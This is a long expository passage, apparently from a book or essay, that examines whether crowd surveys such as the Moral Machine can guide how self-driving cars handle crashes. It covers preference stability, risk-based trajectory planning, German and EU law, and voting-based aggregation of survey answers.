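### The same question on another day

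If an answer reflects what someone wants, they should usually give the same answer a week later. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), using kidney allocation instead of driving dilemmas. They showed people pairs of imaginary patients who differed in, for example, how many years of life they would gain and how long they had waited, and asked which patient should get the only available kidney. People judged 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise.

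When one patient had a clearly better claim, people almost never changed their answer. On controversial pairs, they departed from their usual answer about 10 to 18% of the time. Only 5 of the 52 people in the larger of the two studies gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

In one of the controversial pairs, an underweight patient would gain ten years and an obese patient would gain twenty. The underweight patient had an elderly dependent and had waited two years longer. Participants chose the underweight patient 52.9% of the time, which would count as a majority in a one-off survey. But individuals departed from their usual answer to this pair about 14% of the time, so Boerstler and colleagues doubt that the 52.9% shows a real preference.

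Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the inconsistent answers. People took longer over answers that broke with their usual choice (13.7 seconds on average for this pair, against 9.1), and when the software asked them to confirm a choice, they went back less than 2% of the time. They changed their answers most when the weights that fitted their other choices put the two patients nearly level. Some may have been indifferent, since a person who thinks two patients have equal claims can pick a different one each day without changing her mind.

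Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Predictions for the same person on two different days matched on 79.6% of pairs, while predictions for two different people matched on 73.4%. This gap understates how much more people resemble themselves than they resemble strangers, because each same-person model was fitted to a single session, while the models of different people were fitted to all their sessions and so contained less random error. A better benchmark is an artificial respondent who always follows one fixed rule. Predictions from its single-session models matched on 88.6% of pairs, which suggests that real people do shift somewhat from day to day.

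These samples were small and American, and answers about kidneys may not carry over to cars. But Boerstler and colleagues note that Paul Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (2023) had found similar instability in sacrificial dilemmas, where 8 to 20% of participants changed their answer about whether someone should sacrifice a few people. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger kidney study, analysed responses from 404 people over three to five sessions and found that they changed their answers to repeated pairs 6 to 20% of the time.

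If these changes are random, they don't do much damage to a survey with millions of answers. Suppose that people's considered choices would spare the younger group 75% of the time, which is an AMCE of 0.50, and that everyone presses the wrong button 14% of the time. The younger group then survives in 0.75 × 0.86 + 0.25 × 0.14 = 68% of cases. The AMCE shrinks to 0.36, so the survey understates the preference but gets its direction right.

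Random error may not explain all the changes in people's answers. Keswani and colleagues found that many of their steadier participants relied more and more on a single feature as the sessions went on. They may have been taking a shortcut because they were tired, or they may have been working out, over several hundred choices, what they thought mattered most. An engineer should ignore the change if it came from fatigue and follow it if it came from reflection, but can't tell which from the clicks alone. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to ask people for their reasons.

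### Reasons behind the choice

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) conducted 20 interviews with members of the American public. They asked participants which patient features should count, then had them decide between pairs of patients and explain their decisions. Two of the pairs came from work by Boerstler and colleagues, who included some of the same researchers.

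The usual model of such choices, a preference vector with fixed weights, implies that a second child counts as much as the first. But one interviewee thought losing a parent was so terrible for any child that it made no difference whether a patient had one child or two. Ten of the 20 interviewees used thresholds or other transformations of this sort. Others ignored a gap of two years on the waiting list because it was small, though a larger gap would have counted. Some gave a feature more or less weight depending on the rest of the case, for example counting dependents only if the patient was young enough to have small children. Fixed weights cannot represent any of this faithfully, although they may still predict many of the choices.

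A more flexible model would fit better, but it still wouldn't show why a feature mattered. Interviewees who favoured the patient with the longer wait gave different reasons. Some thought that patient's need was more urgent, some wanted to make up for years of dialysis, and others thought it fair to serve people in order. These reasons can support the same choice in one pair and different choices in the next. If a doctor reported that the patient with the longer wait was in stable health, someone concerned with urgency might change her answer, while someone who wanted to serve people in order would not.

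Four of the 20 interviewees changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant while explaining their views. One had said that a patient's working hours should not count, but when shown an actual pair of patients, began to treat the ability to work as a sign of quality of life, "even though I said that shouldn't matter". Six lacked confidence in their decisions, and some of them said that more information might change their answers. Another interviewee said after choosing, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision". In a survey with two buttons, that choice counts as much as one the respondent found obvious.

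Twenty interviews are too few to show how common these patterns are in the population. The interviewer's questions may also have prompted some of the second thoughts. If so, that would be a problem for premise 1, because it would mean that asking people for their reasons can change what they want.

### Judging the machine or its makers

Participants in the Moral Machine judged what the car should do in scenarios that showed no programmer. The conclusion of the survey argument, however, is an instruction to engineers. If people hold engineers to a different standard, their answers about the car don't quite support that instruction.

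In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) gave 1,002 American adults a trolley dilemma. Four miners are on a runaway train that will crash and kill them unless it is diverted to a side track, where it will kill one other miner. Each participant read one of four versions, which differed in who or what was being judged, and said whether diverting the train was permissible and whether it should happen.

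| Under judgement | Should divert | May divert |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 73.1% | 71.1% |
| A repair robot | 78.7% | 71.1% |
| A repair robot that engineers had programmed | 68.3% | 61.8% |
| The engineers who programmed the robot | 65.3% | 62.9% |

Participants judged the robot and the repairman about alike. The 5.6-point gap between them on the "should" question could easily be chance. But mentioning the engineers cut support for diverting the robot's train by about 10 points, and support was 13 points lower when participants judged the engineers themselves. Both differences are statistically significant. The 7.8-point gap between the engineers and the repairman just misses the usual threshold for significance.

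Every robot has programmers, so mentioning them told participants little they couldn't have worked out. Chen and Xie offer two explanations of why it mattered. A repairman makes one terrible decision in an emergency, whereas an engineer has time to reflect and turns the sacrifice into a standing policy. Participants may also have objected to handing such decisions to a machine at all, whatever it then does. These moral views have different consequences for a manufacturer, because a car that simply stayed on course would not satisfy someone who thinks people should make the decision themselves.

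Despite this effect, about two-thirds of participants still wanted the engineers to program the sacrifice. The effect comes from one scenario in one country, but it suggests that a survey about cars may overstate support for what engineers would have to do. The answers also support Thomson's point about "may" and "should", since 89 participants thought that diverting the train was impermissible but should happen anyway, and 43 thought it was permissible but should not happen.

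Self-interest also has some influence on people's answers. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* describes an experiment by Frank and colleagues in which people who imagined themselves as the passenger were more willing to sacrifice a pedestrian than people who imagined themselves as the pedestrian. Even so, most of the imagined passengers chose to sacrifice the passenger.

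### Measuring a preference or making one

In their reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad and colleagues left open two explanations for the conflicting results. The different methods might be imperfect measures of one stable set of preferences, or they might bring out different parts of "fragmented, inconsistent preferences that have yet to be solidified". Psychologists who favour the second view speak of preference construction, meaning that people partly work out what they want as they choose.

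If people had fixed preferences, changing the method would make their answers noisier but wouldn't shift them consistently in one direction. By that test, the preference about gender looks fixed. Most people want cars to ignore gender, and they say so whether the alternative to the forced choice is a slogan about equality, an explicit rule or an unlabelled slider. The forced choice hid this view. Status is similar, and the forced-choice answers about it would mislead an engineer who took them as instructions.

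Age is different, because the share of people who want cars to disregard it ranges from 41% to 77% depending on the third option, and no figure is obviously the true one. "Treat them equally" lets people endorse a principle without seeing a child die for it. "Stay on course" makes them picture the child, but it also ties the principle to one particular rule. Most people have probably never had to decide how a machine should weigh a child against a pensioner, and the kidney studies suggest that answers are least settled when questions are close and unfamiliar. Premise 1 therefore holds for some features and fails for others, and nobody can tell which from forced choices alone.

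## Whether crash dilemmas represent the choices that cars face

Suppose a survey captured exactly what people want a car to do when its brakes fail in front of five pedestrians. An engineer could use the result only if cars face choices like that one, or if the answers carry over to the choices cars do face. This is premise 2 of the survey argument.

The scenarios are far-fetched. Awad and colleagues admit that a visitor to the Moral Machine has to accept not only that the brakes have failed, but also that the car is approaching a crossing at an unsafe speed and that the pedestrians stay where they are. But rarity alone is a weak objection, because rare situations are bound to occur over enough miles, and the software will do something when they do. Himmelreich (2018) declines to use this objection in *Never Mind the Trolley*, even though he argues against treating such cases as central to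 the ethics of self-driving cars. Awad and colleagues add that the press covered the first few crashes of self-driving cars far more heavily than ordinary crashes, so a single real dilemma could badly damage public trust. The more serious objections are about what the scenarios leave out.

### Nobody knows who will die

In a trolley case, everyone knows who will die on each path, whereas a car's software works with estimates. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, imagines a car that estimates a 90% chance that there is a pedestrian on the pavement ahead, a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and a 98% chance that its blind spot is clear. Together, these figures give a 63% chance of somebody in the road ahead and a 2% chance of a vehicle alongside, but whether the car should change lanes also depends on how badly each collision would injure people.

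Uncertainty also adds options. Goodall points out that in the tunnel problem, the car could swerve as far as possible without touching the wall, and the child might move just far enough to survive. A survey in which each choice leads to a certain death cannot include this option.

In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, Nyholm and Smids (2016) describe a heavy truck that leaves its lane and heads for a car with five passengers. The car can escape only by mounting the pavement, where an elderly man is walking. Unlike in a trolley case, the outcomes are uncertain. The car can't determine how much the truck is carrying or how slippery the road is. The truck driver may brake or steer back, and the pedestrian may jump clear. Many people who would refuse to save the five if the man were certain to die might accept a 1% chance of killing him. Their answer about certain death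 doesn't show how much risk to him they would accept.

Himmelreich suspects that a car seldom faces both an unavoidable collision and a real choice of victim. If the car is going slowly enough to choose, hitting a wall would probably injure its passenger but not kill him, so the two harms are no longer equal. At a speed that would kill the passenger, the car probably can't steer well enough to choose. Himmelreich offers this only as a worry, because it depends on engineering facts that he cannot settle.

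*Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* goes further and argues from vehicle dynamics that the best response to all such dilemmas is the car's best emergency stop. A tyre's grip is limited, so a car that uses some of it to swerve has less left for braking. This may well be good advice for most emergencies, but it leaves the danger with whoever is in front of the car. It also doesn't address how much room a car should leave a cyclist before any emergency begins.

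### A policy written in advance

Nyholm and Smids point out that the morally important decisions about a car come well before any crash, when people plan how it will respond. The bystander in a trolley case has only seconds to decide and a few stipulated facts to go on. Engineers, lawyers, manufacturers and ordinary citizens all have a stake in the plan for a car, and they can take into account anything they consider relevant.

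Himmelreich thinks work on the ethics of self-driving cars should focus more on ordinary driving. His example is a pedestrian crossing with poor visibility. A human driver slows down by feel, but software needs a precise rule, and every car that runs the software will apply it at every such crossing. Copying human drivers would not solve the problem, because they tend to yield differently depending on a pedestrian's age, race and income.

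The rule also has to balance safety against travel time. Goodall reports that in 2015 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing a death at $9.4 million and saving an hour of a person's travel time at $13.30. At these values, preventing one death is worth as much as saving about 700,000 hours of travel, or roughly 80 years. Whether that rate is right is clearly a moral question about cars, but the Moral Machine's dilemmas did not cover it.

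It also left out most questions of responsibility. The dilemmas varied whether pedestrians were crossing legally, but they didn't cover what a manufacturer should be responsible for, or what responsibility a society takes on when it allows such cars on its roads. Nyholm and Smids think nobody can design a crash policy without settling those matters. Himmelreich gives an example of how liability law can distort such a policy. American courts base damages partly on the income that a victim's dependents lose, so a manufacturer has a financial reason to take more care around high earners, and could have its cars drive more slowly in rich neighbourhoods.

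A car's sensors also can't detect much of what the Moral Machine showed its visitors. Nyholm and Smids think that facial recognition might estimate a pedestrian's age with some confidence, but that any estimate of his health would be a guess. The site labelled people as executives or as homeless, which sensors can't detect. A car has a better chance of counting people, telling a human from a dog and checking whether the light is red. So the objection is strong for dilemmas about status and fitness, weaker for those about age, and weak for those about the number of people.

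### What an idealised case can still show

An unrealistic case can still be informative. As *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* argues, a critic of trolley cases has to identify a difference between them and real crashes that stops conclusions about the cases from applying to the crashes.

*Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) compares trolley cases to the ideal gas law, PV = nRT. The law assumes particles that take up no space and lose no energy when they collide. No such gas exists, yet the law describes many real gases well. Keeling argues that a trolley case can similarly isolate how one property of an act affects whether the act is permissible.

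Keeling imagines a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car can brake, in which case the motorcyclist will hit and kill the pedestrians, or accelerate into him, which would kill him and save them. If avoiding harm were all that mattered, the car would have to hit him. Keeling thinks the car is permitted to brake, and concludes that the difference between doing harm and allowing it also matters. Designers can learn this from the case even if they never expect it to happen. Paulo (2023) also defends the comparison in *The Trolley Problem in the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, arguing that some car dilemmas are directly analogous to Thomson's bystander and footbridge cases.

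Keeling has an answer about uncertainty, too. On the standard theory of decisions under risk, the value of an act is

expected utility = Σ P(world) × u(outcome of the act in that world)

where P is the probability of each way things might be and u measures how good or bad the outcome is. Trolley cases help only with u, but a designer needs u before she can average it.

This works if moral reasons weaken in exact proportion to probability, which is disputed. Someone who believes you may never kill one person to save five has no obvious answer when the chance of killing is 1%. Goodall suggests that the value of a life should rise more than proportionally as death becomes more likely, because people don't apply the price of a statistical life to miners trapped underground. If he is right, verdicts about deaths that are certain to happen are an unreliable guide to which risks people would accept.

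Keeling's defence also doesn't support the survey argument enough. He wants philosophers to compare cases, extract principles and bring them to the engineers and others who design the car. He grants that there is a decisive objection to using trolley cases as inputs to a crash algorithm. Such an algorithm needs knowledge that a car doesn't have, and it needs explicit rules, whereas much driving software learns its behaviour from data. Fitting weights to millions of survey answers and putting them into a car is close to the use he rejects.

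### Scoring paths by risk

Awad and colleagues have a reply that suits surveys better, called the statistical trolley problem. A car driving between a truck and a cyclist shifts risk from one to the other whenever it moves sideways in its lane, so the choice of how to program it matters even if no car ever meets a dilemma. Suppose that conventional cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. Program A would kill 15 passengers and 5 cyclists, and Program B would kill 1 passenger and 19 cyclists. Both would save 80 lives, but Program A would cut deaths in each group by at least three-quarters, while Program B would save 79 passengers and only one cyclist.

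Risk-based planning deals with such choices directly. The software lists the paths the car could take over the next few seconds. For each path, it estimates how likely a collision with each road user is and how much harm the collision would do, then multiplies the two to get that person's risk. It then applies a rule to choose a path.

Suppose a crate falls off a lorry in front of Ruth's car, too close for the car to stop. The car can pass the crate on one side, close to a cyclist, or on the other, partly in the way of an oncoming car. Harm runs from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst), and the numbers are invented:

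| Road user | Risk if the car passes near the cyclist | Risk if it passes near the oncoming car |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1% × 0.2 = 0.002 | 8% × 0.3 = 0.024 |
| Cyclist | 5% × 0.8 = 0.040 | 1% × 0.8 = 0.008 |
| Oncoming driver | 1% × 0.2 = 0.002 | 8% × 0.3 = 0.024 |
| Total | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Highest individual risk | 0.040 | 0.024 |

A car that minimises total risk passes near the cyclist, and so does a car that protects only Ruth. But a car that gives priority to the worst-off person, an idea associated with the political philosopher John Rawls, passes near the oncoming car, because then nobody bears a risk above 0.024.

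### A planner that spreads risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner along these lines and published the code. It works in four steps:

1. It generates many possible trajectories and calculates every road user's risk on each.
2. It sorts the trajectories by validity. One that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk is available only if there is no better kind. A car behind a cyclist, for example, may not make a risky overtaking manoeuvre, because it can stay where it is.
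3. It gives each remaining trajectory a cost for risk, discomfort and lost time. If no trajectory is valid, only risk counts.
4. It carries out the trajectory with the lowest cost, then starts again at the next time step.

The collision probabilities come from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go. To estimate harm, Geisslinger and colleagues fitted a formula to American crash records, using the speeds and masses of the two parties, the angle of the collision and the area of impact. Mass matters because the lighter party's speed changes more. When a 1,500 kg car hits an 80 kg pedestrian, the formula assigns about 95% of the change in speed to the pedestrian. The researchers deliberately left age, gender and other personal characteristics out of the model.

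The risk part of the cost combines four principles:

risk cost = w₁ × average risk + w₂ × average gap between two people's risks + w₃ × (greatest possible harm)^γ − w₁ × responsibility discount

The w's are weights, and γ adjusts how much the greatest harm counts. The discount reduces the weight of risks to people who helped create the danger, for instance by breaking a traffic rule, though never to zero. Risks to drivers of heavy vehicles always count slightly less because of the danger these drivers bring to the road.

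Geisslinger and colleagues call the third principle maximin and trace it to Rawls, but it ranks paths by the worst possible injury, however unlikely. It has no effect in the crate example, because a collision would injure the cyclist equally badly (0.8) on either path. If responsibility, comfort and time are left aside, a car that weighted the principles equally would move towards the oncoming driver, because the risks are more even on that path. The car would pass near the cyclist only if average risk had more than about 3.7 times the weight of equality.

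The team tested the ethical planner with equal weights in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded in real traffic and some designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner that minimised only the risk to the car and a standard planner that ignored risk. They examined the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. Risks to the car were similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but the ethical planner imposed much lower risks on others, especially pedestrians and cyclists.

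The simulated accidents only partly supported this. Pedestrians and cyclists suffered about as much harm under the ethical planner as under the selfish one, which Geisslinger and colleagues attribute to errors in the risk model and the small number of accidents. So there is good evidence that the planner lowers the risks it calculates, but much weaker evidence that it would protect the most vulnerable people from injury. The team could not test the responsibility principle, because the simulated road users didn't react to the car. They also acknowledge that software may be unable to tell a pedestrian who runs into the road carelessly from one who is fleeing an attacker.

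### What companies publish and the law requires

Companies have said little about whom their cars would hit. *Empirical Essays in Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Martins Martinho, 2022) compared industry reports with the academic literature. Trolley problems dominated the literature, but the reports didn't discuss them, although some alluded to extreme situations where a crash is unavoidable. Companies seemed to be limiting their liability by relying on traffic rules, rapid investigations and collision avoidance.

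Crash records can't be used to estimate how often dilemmas arise. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes comparisons of its crash rates with those of human drivers, and American regulators require companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. These records show what a car hit, but not whom it would have hit on another path.

The law has been more explicit, at least about which factors may not guide a car's choices. Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of 2021 requires an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If every path endangers somebody's life, the system may not weigh lives by personal characteristics. A government ethics commission had already recommended this ban. The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles contain the same ban, and also forbid a car to put its passengers' lives above those of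 people outside it. Geisslinger and colleagues quote a UN framework document, which states that an automated vehicle "shall not cause any non-tolerable risk". This wording does not specify how much risk is tolerable.

Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, refers to the German Act's "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas. The term fits because the Act rules out some reasons for choosing a path without specifying which path to choose. A manufacturer in Germany may not use the Moral Machine's results on age, gender or status, however accurate they are, but it still has to decide what to do about Ruth, the cyclist and the oncoming driver.

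### Who sets the weights

Calculating risks can make such a decision look technical. Goodall reproduces a table from a Google patent about a car stuck behind a truck at a junction. The car's sensors would have a clearer view of the traffic light from the next lane, and the table lists the risks of moving there. Being hit by a large truck has a magnitude of 5,000 and a probability of 0.01%, which gives a penalty of 0.5. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, which gives a penalty of 1. These figures are only illustrative, but whoever chooses the real ones decides how a pedestrian's life compares with a damaged car and a shaken passenger.

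Even a planner that gives all lives equal weight can treat people unfairly. Goodall describes another patent, in which a car between a large truck and a small car moves away from the truck because a crash with the small car would do less damage. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes and drivers of small cars slightly more. The drivers of small cars, who may also be poorer, had no say in this. A car programmed to minimise harm that must hit one of two motorcyclists will also always hit the one wearing a helmet.

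So risk-based planning still involves the value question, in a different form. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) gives an unusually clear example, a planner that can switch between minimising the risk to one road user and minimising the risk to another. Somebody has to decide whose risk it minimises. Geisslinger and colleagues leave their weights and the maximum acceptable risk to a "social consensus", and propose user studies to find out what people prefer.

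Surveys are therefore still relevant, but they would have to ask different questions, such as how to divide small risks between people in cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and how much delay respondents would accept to reduce those risks. The Moral Machine's finding that people want to save more lives helps somewhat in deciding how much weight to give average risk. Its closest result on dividing risk between people inside and outside the car is the preference for pedestrians over passengers, which was weak and unstable.

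## How many answers become one decision rule

People will give different answers to any survey, but a car needs a single rule. Premise 3 of the survey argument is that designers can combine the answers into such a rule without losing what matters. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) sets out the most detailed proposal for doing so.

The team, which included several makers of the Moral Machine, meant the system as a last resort, for cases where the car has no technical solution and the law doesn't determine what it should do.

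### Four steps from clicks to a choice

1. **Collect.** The team took 18,254,285 choices between two outcomes, made by 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine.
2. **Learn.** From each visitor's choices, software estimates a preference vector with 23 weights. Twenty are for the types of character, and the others are for the total number of characters, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally.
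3. **Summarise.** The software averages the 1.3 million vectors into one.
4. **Aggregate.** When the car meets a dilemma, it uses the average vector to predict how society would rank the options, and applies a voting rule to that prediction.

The third step is there for speed, because a car with a split second to act can't consult 1.3 million models.

For the second step, the team used the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which grew out of psychological work from the 1920s. It assumes that a voter's view of an outcome has a fixed part and a random part:

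U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + noise

The x's are the features of the outcome and the w's are the voter's weights. The noise follows a bell curve with a variance of ½, and the voter picks whichever outcome has the higher U at that moment. If the fixed part is the outcome's score, then

P(voter picks A over B) = Φ(score of A − score of B)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 84%, and a lead of two gives 98%. The software looks for the weights that make the voter's actual choices most probable.

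In an invented case, the only features of an outcome are how many children and how many adults it spares, and the car can spare either one child or two adults.

| Voter | Weight per child | Weight per adult | Score for one child | Score for two adults | Chance of picking the child |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 16% |
| Ben | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 16% |
| Carla | 6 | 0.5 | 6 | 1 | Almost 100% |
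| Average vector | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 84% |

The car uses only the last row, so it spares the child, even though two of the three voters would rather spare the adults. If it had predicted each voter's answer separately and added up the chances, the child would have received 44% of the vote and the adults 56%.

Carla gets her way because her weights are large. The model gives everybody the same amount of noise, so large weights mean that a voter's choices are very predictable. Carla's choices may be predictable because she cares a great deal, or because she follows a simple rule and never thinks about it.

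### Why the voting rule stops mattering

The choice of voting rule can change the winner. Suppose five people vote on three paths. Three rank the paths A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. Under plurality, which counts only first places, A wins by three votes to two. The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so B wins by seven points to six.

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that designers of their system don't have to choose between such rules. If the rankings come from a Thurstone–Mosteller model, the option with the highest score wins, or at least ties for first place, under every rule that meets three conditions:

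- It treats all voters alike.
- It treats all options alike.
- It never turns an option from a winner into a loser because voters moved it up their rankings.

Plurality, Borda and most other well-known rules qualify. The car can therefore skip the election and simply pick the option with the highest score.

For the proof, suppose A has a higher score than B, but a rule elects B and rejects A. Because A's score is higher, every ranking with A above B is at least as common as the same ranking with the two swapped. Swapping A and B in the surplus rankings, meaning those with A above B that have no swapped counterpart, helps B and hurts A, so B should still win and A should still lose. But the electorate is now the original one with the names A and B exchanged, so a rule that treats all options alike must elect A and reject B, which is a contradiction.

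The theorem assumes that all the rankings come from one set of weights, so that people differ only through random noise. Ann, Ben and Carla differ in their weights, and averaging removes that difference before any voting rule is applied. So the theorem doesn't show that the common voting rules would agree for the 1.3 million people who used the website. Noothigattu and colleagues note that a mixture of several models might represent voters more accurately than one average, but their theory wouldn't apply to such a mixture.

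The choice of rule matters again if the system keeps a separate model of each person and combines the rankings the models predict. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* proves that the Borda count is likely to choose the same option from slightly wrong predictions as from people's true rankings. Rules that follow the majority in every pairwise contest lack this robustness.

Borda counts positions in a ranking, not how much a voter cares, so it can choose an option with less total utility than the best one. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) bounds this loss under the Plackett–Luce model, a close relative of Thurstone–Mosteller. The best option has at most β(1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β) times the total utility of Borda's winner, where β is higher the more reliably people vote for what they prefer. At β = 5, the limit is about five times.

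### Testing the average

Noothigattu and colleagues first tested their method on simulated voters whose true weights they knew. With 30 comparisons from each of 20 voters, the learned and true weights gave the same winner among five options 84.3% of the time. With 100 comparisons per voter, this rose to 92.4%.

Each visitor to the Moral Machine made about 14 comparisons, fewer than the number of weights the software had to estimate, so many of the estimates for individual visitors must be rough guesses. The team expected much of the error to cancel out in the average. They also point to later work by Kim and colleagues, who predicted choices better by assuming that voters resemble one another.

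The team then tested averaging on the real data. For 3,000 dilemmas, they compared the average vector's choice with the Borda winner among rankings sampled from the individual voters' models. The two matched 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten, so reversals like the one Carla caused seem to be rare in this population.

This is good evidence that averaging loses little of what the software has learned about the voters. But both sides of the comparison use the same estimated vectors, so it can't show whether those vectors describe the voters accurately. The team had nothing else to check against, because nobody knows what 1.3 million voters would have chosen together. A high match rate over all dilemmas also doesn't show who gets their way when two groups disagree.

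### What a minority gets

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied that question with a deliberately simple model. The population consists of a majority and a minority, and everyone in a group has the same preference vector. A vector is like an arrow, and only its direction affects which option scores higher, because doubling every weight would double every score. They give all the arrows the same length and assume that dilemmas are equally likely to test any direction.

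Under these assumptions, two groups disagree about a share of dilemmas equal to the angle between their arrows divided by 180°. The average arrow lies somewhere between the two, and

share of disputes the minority wins = (angle from majority to average) / (angle from majority to minority)

If the majority's arrow points north and a 30% minority's points east, 90° away, the average is 0.7 north and 0.3 east. This average points 23.2° away from the majority's arrow, so the minority wins 23.2/90, or about 26%, of the disputes.

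If the minority's arrow is instead turned to 150°, it points mostly south and contributes 0.15 east and 0.26 south. The southward part only shortens the majority's arrow, to 0.44 north, and an arrow's length doesn't affect any decision. The average arrow points 18.8° away from the majority's, and the minority wins 12.5% of the disputes.

| Angle between the groups | Dilemmas they disagree about | Disputes a 30% minority wins |
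|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 29.6% |
| 90° | 50% | 25.8% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

So the more the groups disagree, the smaller the share of their disputes that the minority wins.

Averaging gives the minority more influence than majority rule would, because the majority would win every dilemma if the two groups voted on each one separately. Feffer and colleagues use a stricter standard of fairness, under which a group that makes up 30% of the people should prevail in 30% of the disputes. People can reasonably disagree about which standard is right for decisions about who dies.

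These percentages aren't forecasts, because real populations are not two uniform blocs and the Moral Machine's dilemmas didn't test every direction equally. Feffer and colleagues chose uniform groups to show the effect of averaging clearly, and they argue that the problem would remain in more varied populations.

### Exaggerating to move the average

We have assumed so far that everyone answers honestly, but averaging gives people a reason to exaggerate, as when someone gives a restaurant one star to pull down its rating.

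In the earlier example with the groups at 90°, honest answers produce an average 23.2° east of north, but the majority wants it to point due north. The majority can achieve this by reporting an arrow 25.4° *west* of north. The westward part of that arrow (0.7 × sin 25.4° = 0.3) cancels the minority's eastward 0.3, so the car follows the majority in every dispute. The minority can't respond by exaggerating, because its honest arrow already pulls the average as far east as 30% of the population can.

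In a pure-strategy equilibrium, each group has settled on one report and neither could do better by changing its own. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute in any such equilibrium. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that points the average exactly where the majority wants it. If the average pointed anywhere else, the majority could do better by changing its report, so the two reports wouldn't be an equilibrium.

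An equilibrium doesn't always exist. With a 30% minority, one exists only if the groups are less than about 155° apart, and with a 45% minority the limit is about 125°. Beyond these limits, at least one group always has a reason to change its report.

Feffer and colleagues argue informally that group members wouldn't need to conspire, because each would have the same reason to exaggerate. But they would need to know the sizes of the groups and where the average currently points. In the model, they can also report their vectors directly. Visitors clicking through 13 pictures on a website had neither that knowledge nor a way to report a vector directly. The temptation to exaggerate would be greater, particularly for organised groups, if a government announced that the next survey would be used to program every car in the country.

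Another way to combine the vectors, taking the median of each weight separately, removes the incentive to lie. In the two-group model, more than half of the people report the majority's weights, so those weights are always the medians. The minority therefore loses every dispute, even when everyone is honest. A different kind of median, the vector with the smallest total distance to all the reported ones, can still reward misreporting.

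Random dictatorship picks one person by lot and uses that person's vector. People have no reason to lie, because their own report might become the rule. A 30% minority supplies the vector 30% of the time. But the method ignores the opinions of everyone who isn't picked, and economists have long objected that it leaves too much to chance. If a manufacturer drew one name for its whole fleet, one person with unusual views could decide how all its cars behave.

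### Kidneys and food

Researchers have built similar systems for decisions that come up far more often than brake failures. In a kidney exchange, patients who have a willing but incompatible donor swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, and several sets may tie. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used public judgements to break these ties.

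The researchers began by asking 100 people which features of a patient should count and which should not, a step left out of the Moral Machine. The most common suggestions were age, behaviour that affects health, and general health. Another 289 people then compared eight fictional patients, who were 30 or 70, drank rarely or heavily, and either had skin cancer in remission or no other major illness. A statistical model turned the pooled answers into a score for each type of patient.

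Noothigattu and colleagues object to using such scores as measures of social benefit. If people choose a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, the young patient's score is nine times as high, but a transplant for her isn't therefore worth nine times as much. Freedman and colleagues shared this worry and repeated their simulations with evenly spaced scores in the same order. The matches hardly changed, which suggests that only the order matters for breaking ties. They refused to use the scores to choose between solutions with different numbers of transplants, because nobody had been asked to compare, say, two favoured patients with three others.

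Breaking ties with the scores made a large difference to some simulated patients. About 62% of patients found a match with or without the scores. But with them, healthy young patients who rarely drank found a match nearly twice as often as old, heavy-drinking patients who had had cancer. Almost all of the effect was on pairs whose blood types made them hard to match.

For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries. Its dispatchers often chose recipients for convenience, and 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. Over a year, the researchers helped donors, recipient organisations, volunteers and staff build an algorithm that recommends where each donation should go.

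Participants contributed much more than a visitor to the Moral Machine could. They answered dozens of comparisons, and most also wrote their own scoring rules, looked at cases where the two methods disagreed, and picked the model that represented them better. One volunteer, who had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, decided while writing a rule that size shouldn't matter, and so seems to have formed a view during the study rather than just reporting an existing one.

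For each donation, Lee and colleagues used every participant's model to rank all the possible recipients, then combined the rankings with a Borda count rather than averaging the models. Almost all the participants thought that some groups should have more votes than others. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. The researchers gave no votes to the people who eat the food because they thought these people knew too little about the delivery process, and relied on the recipient organisations to represent them. Baum and Slavkovik have decisions like these in mind when they warn that moral choices come before any counting.

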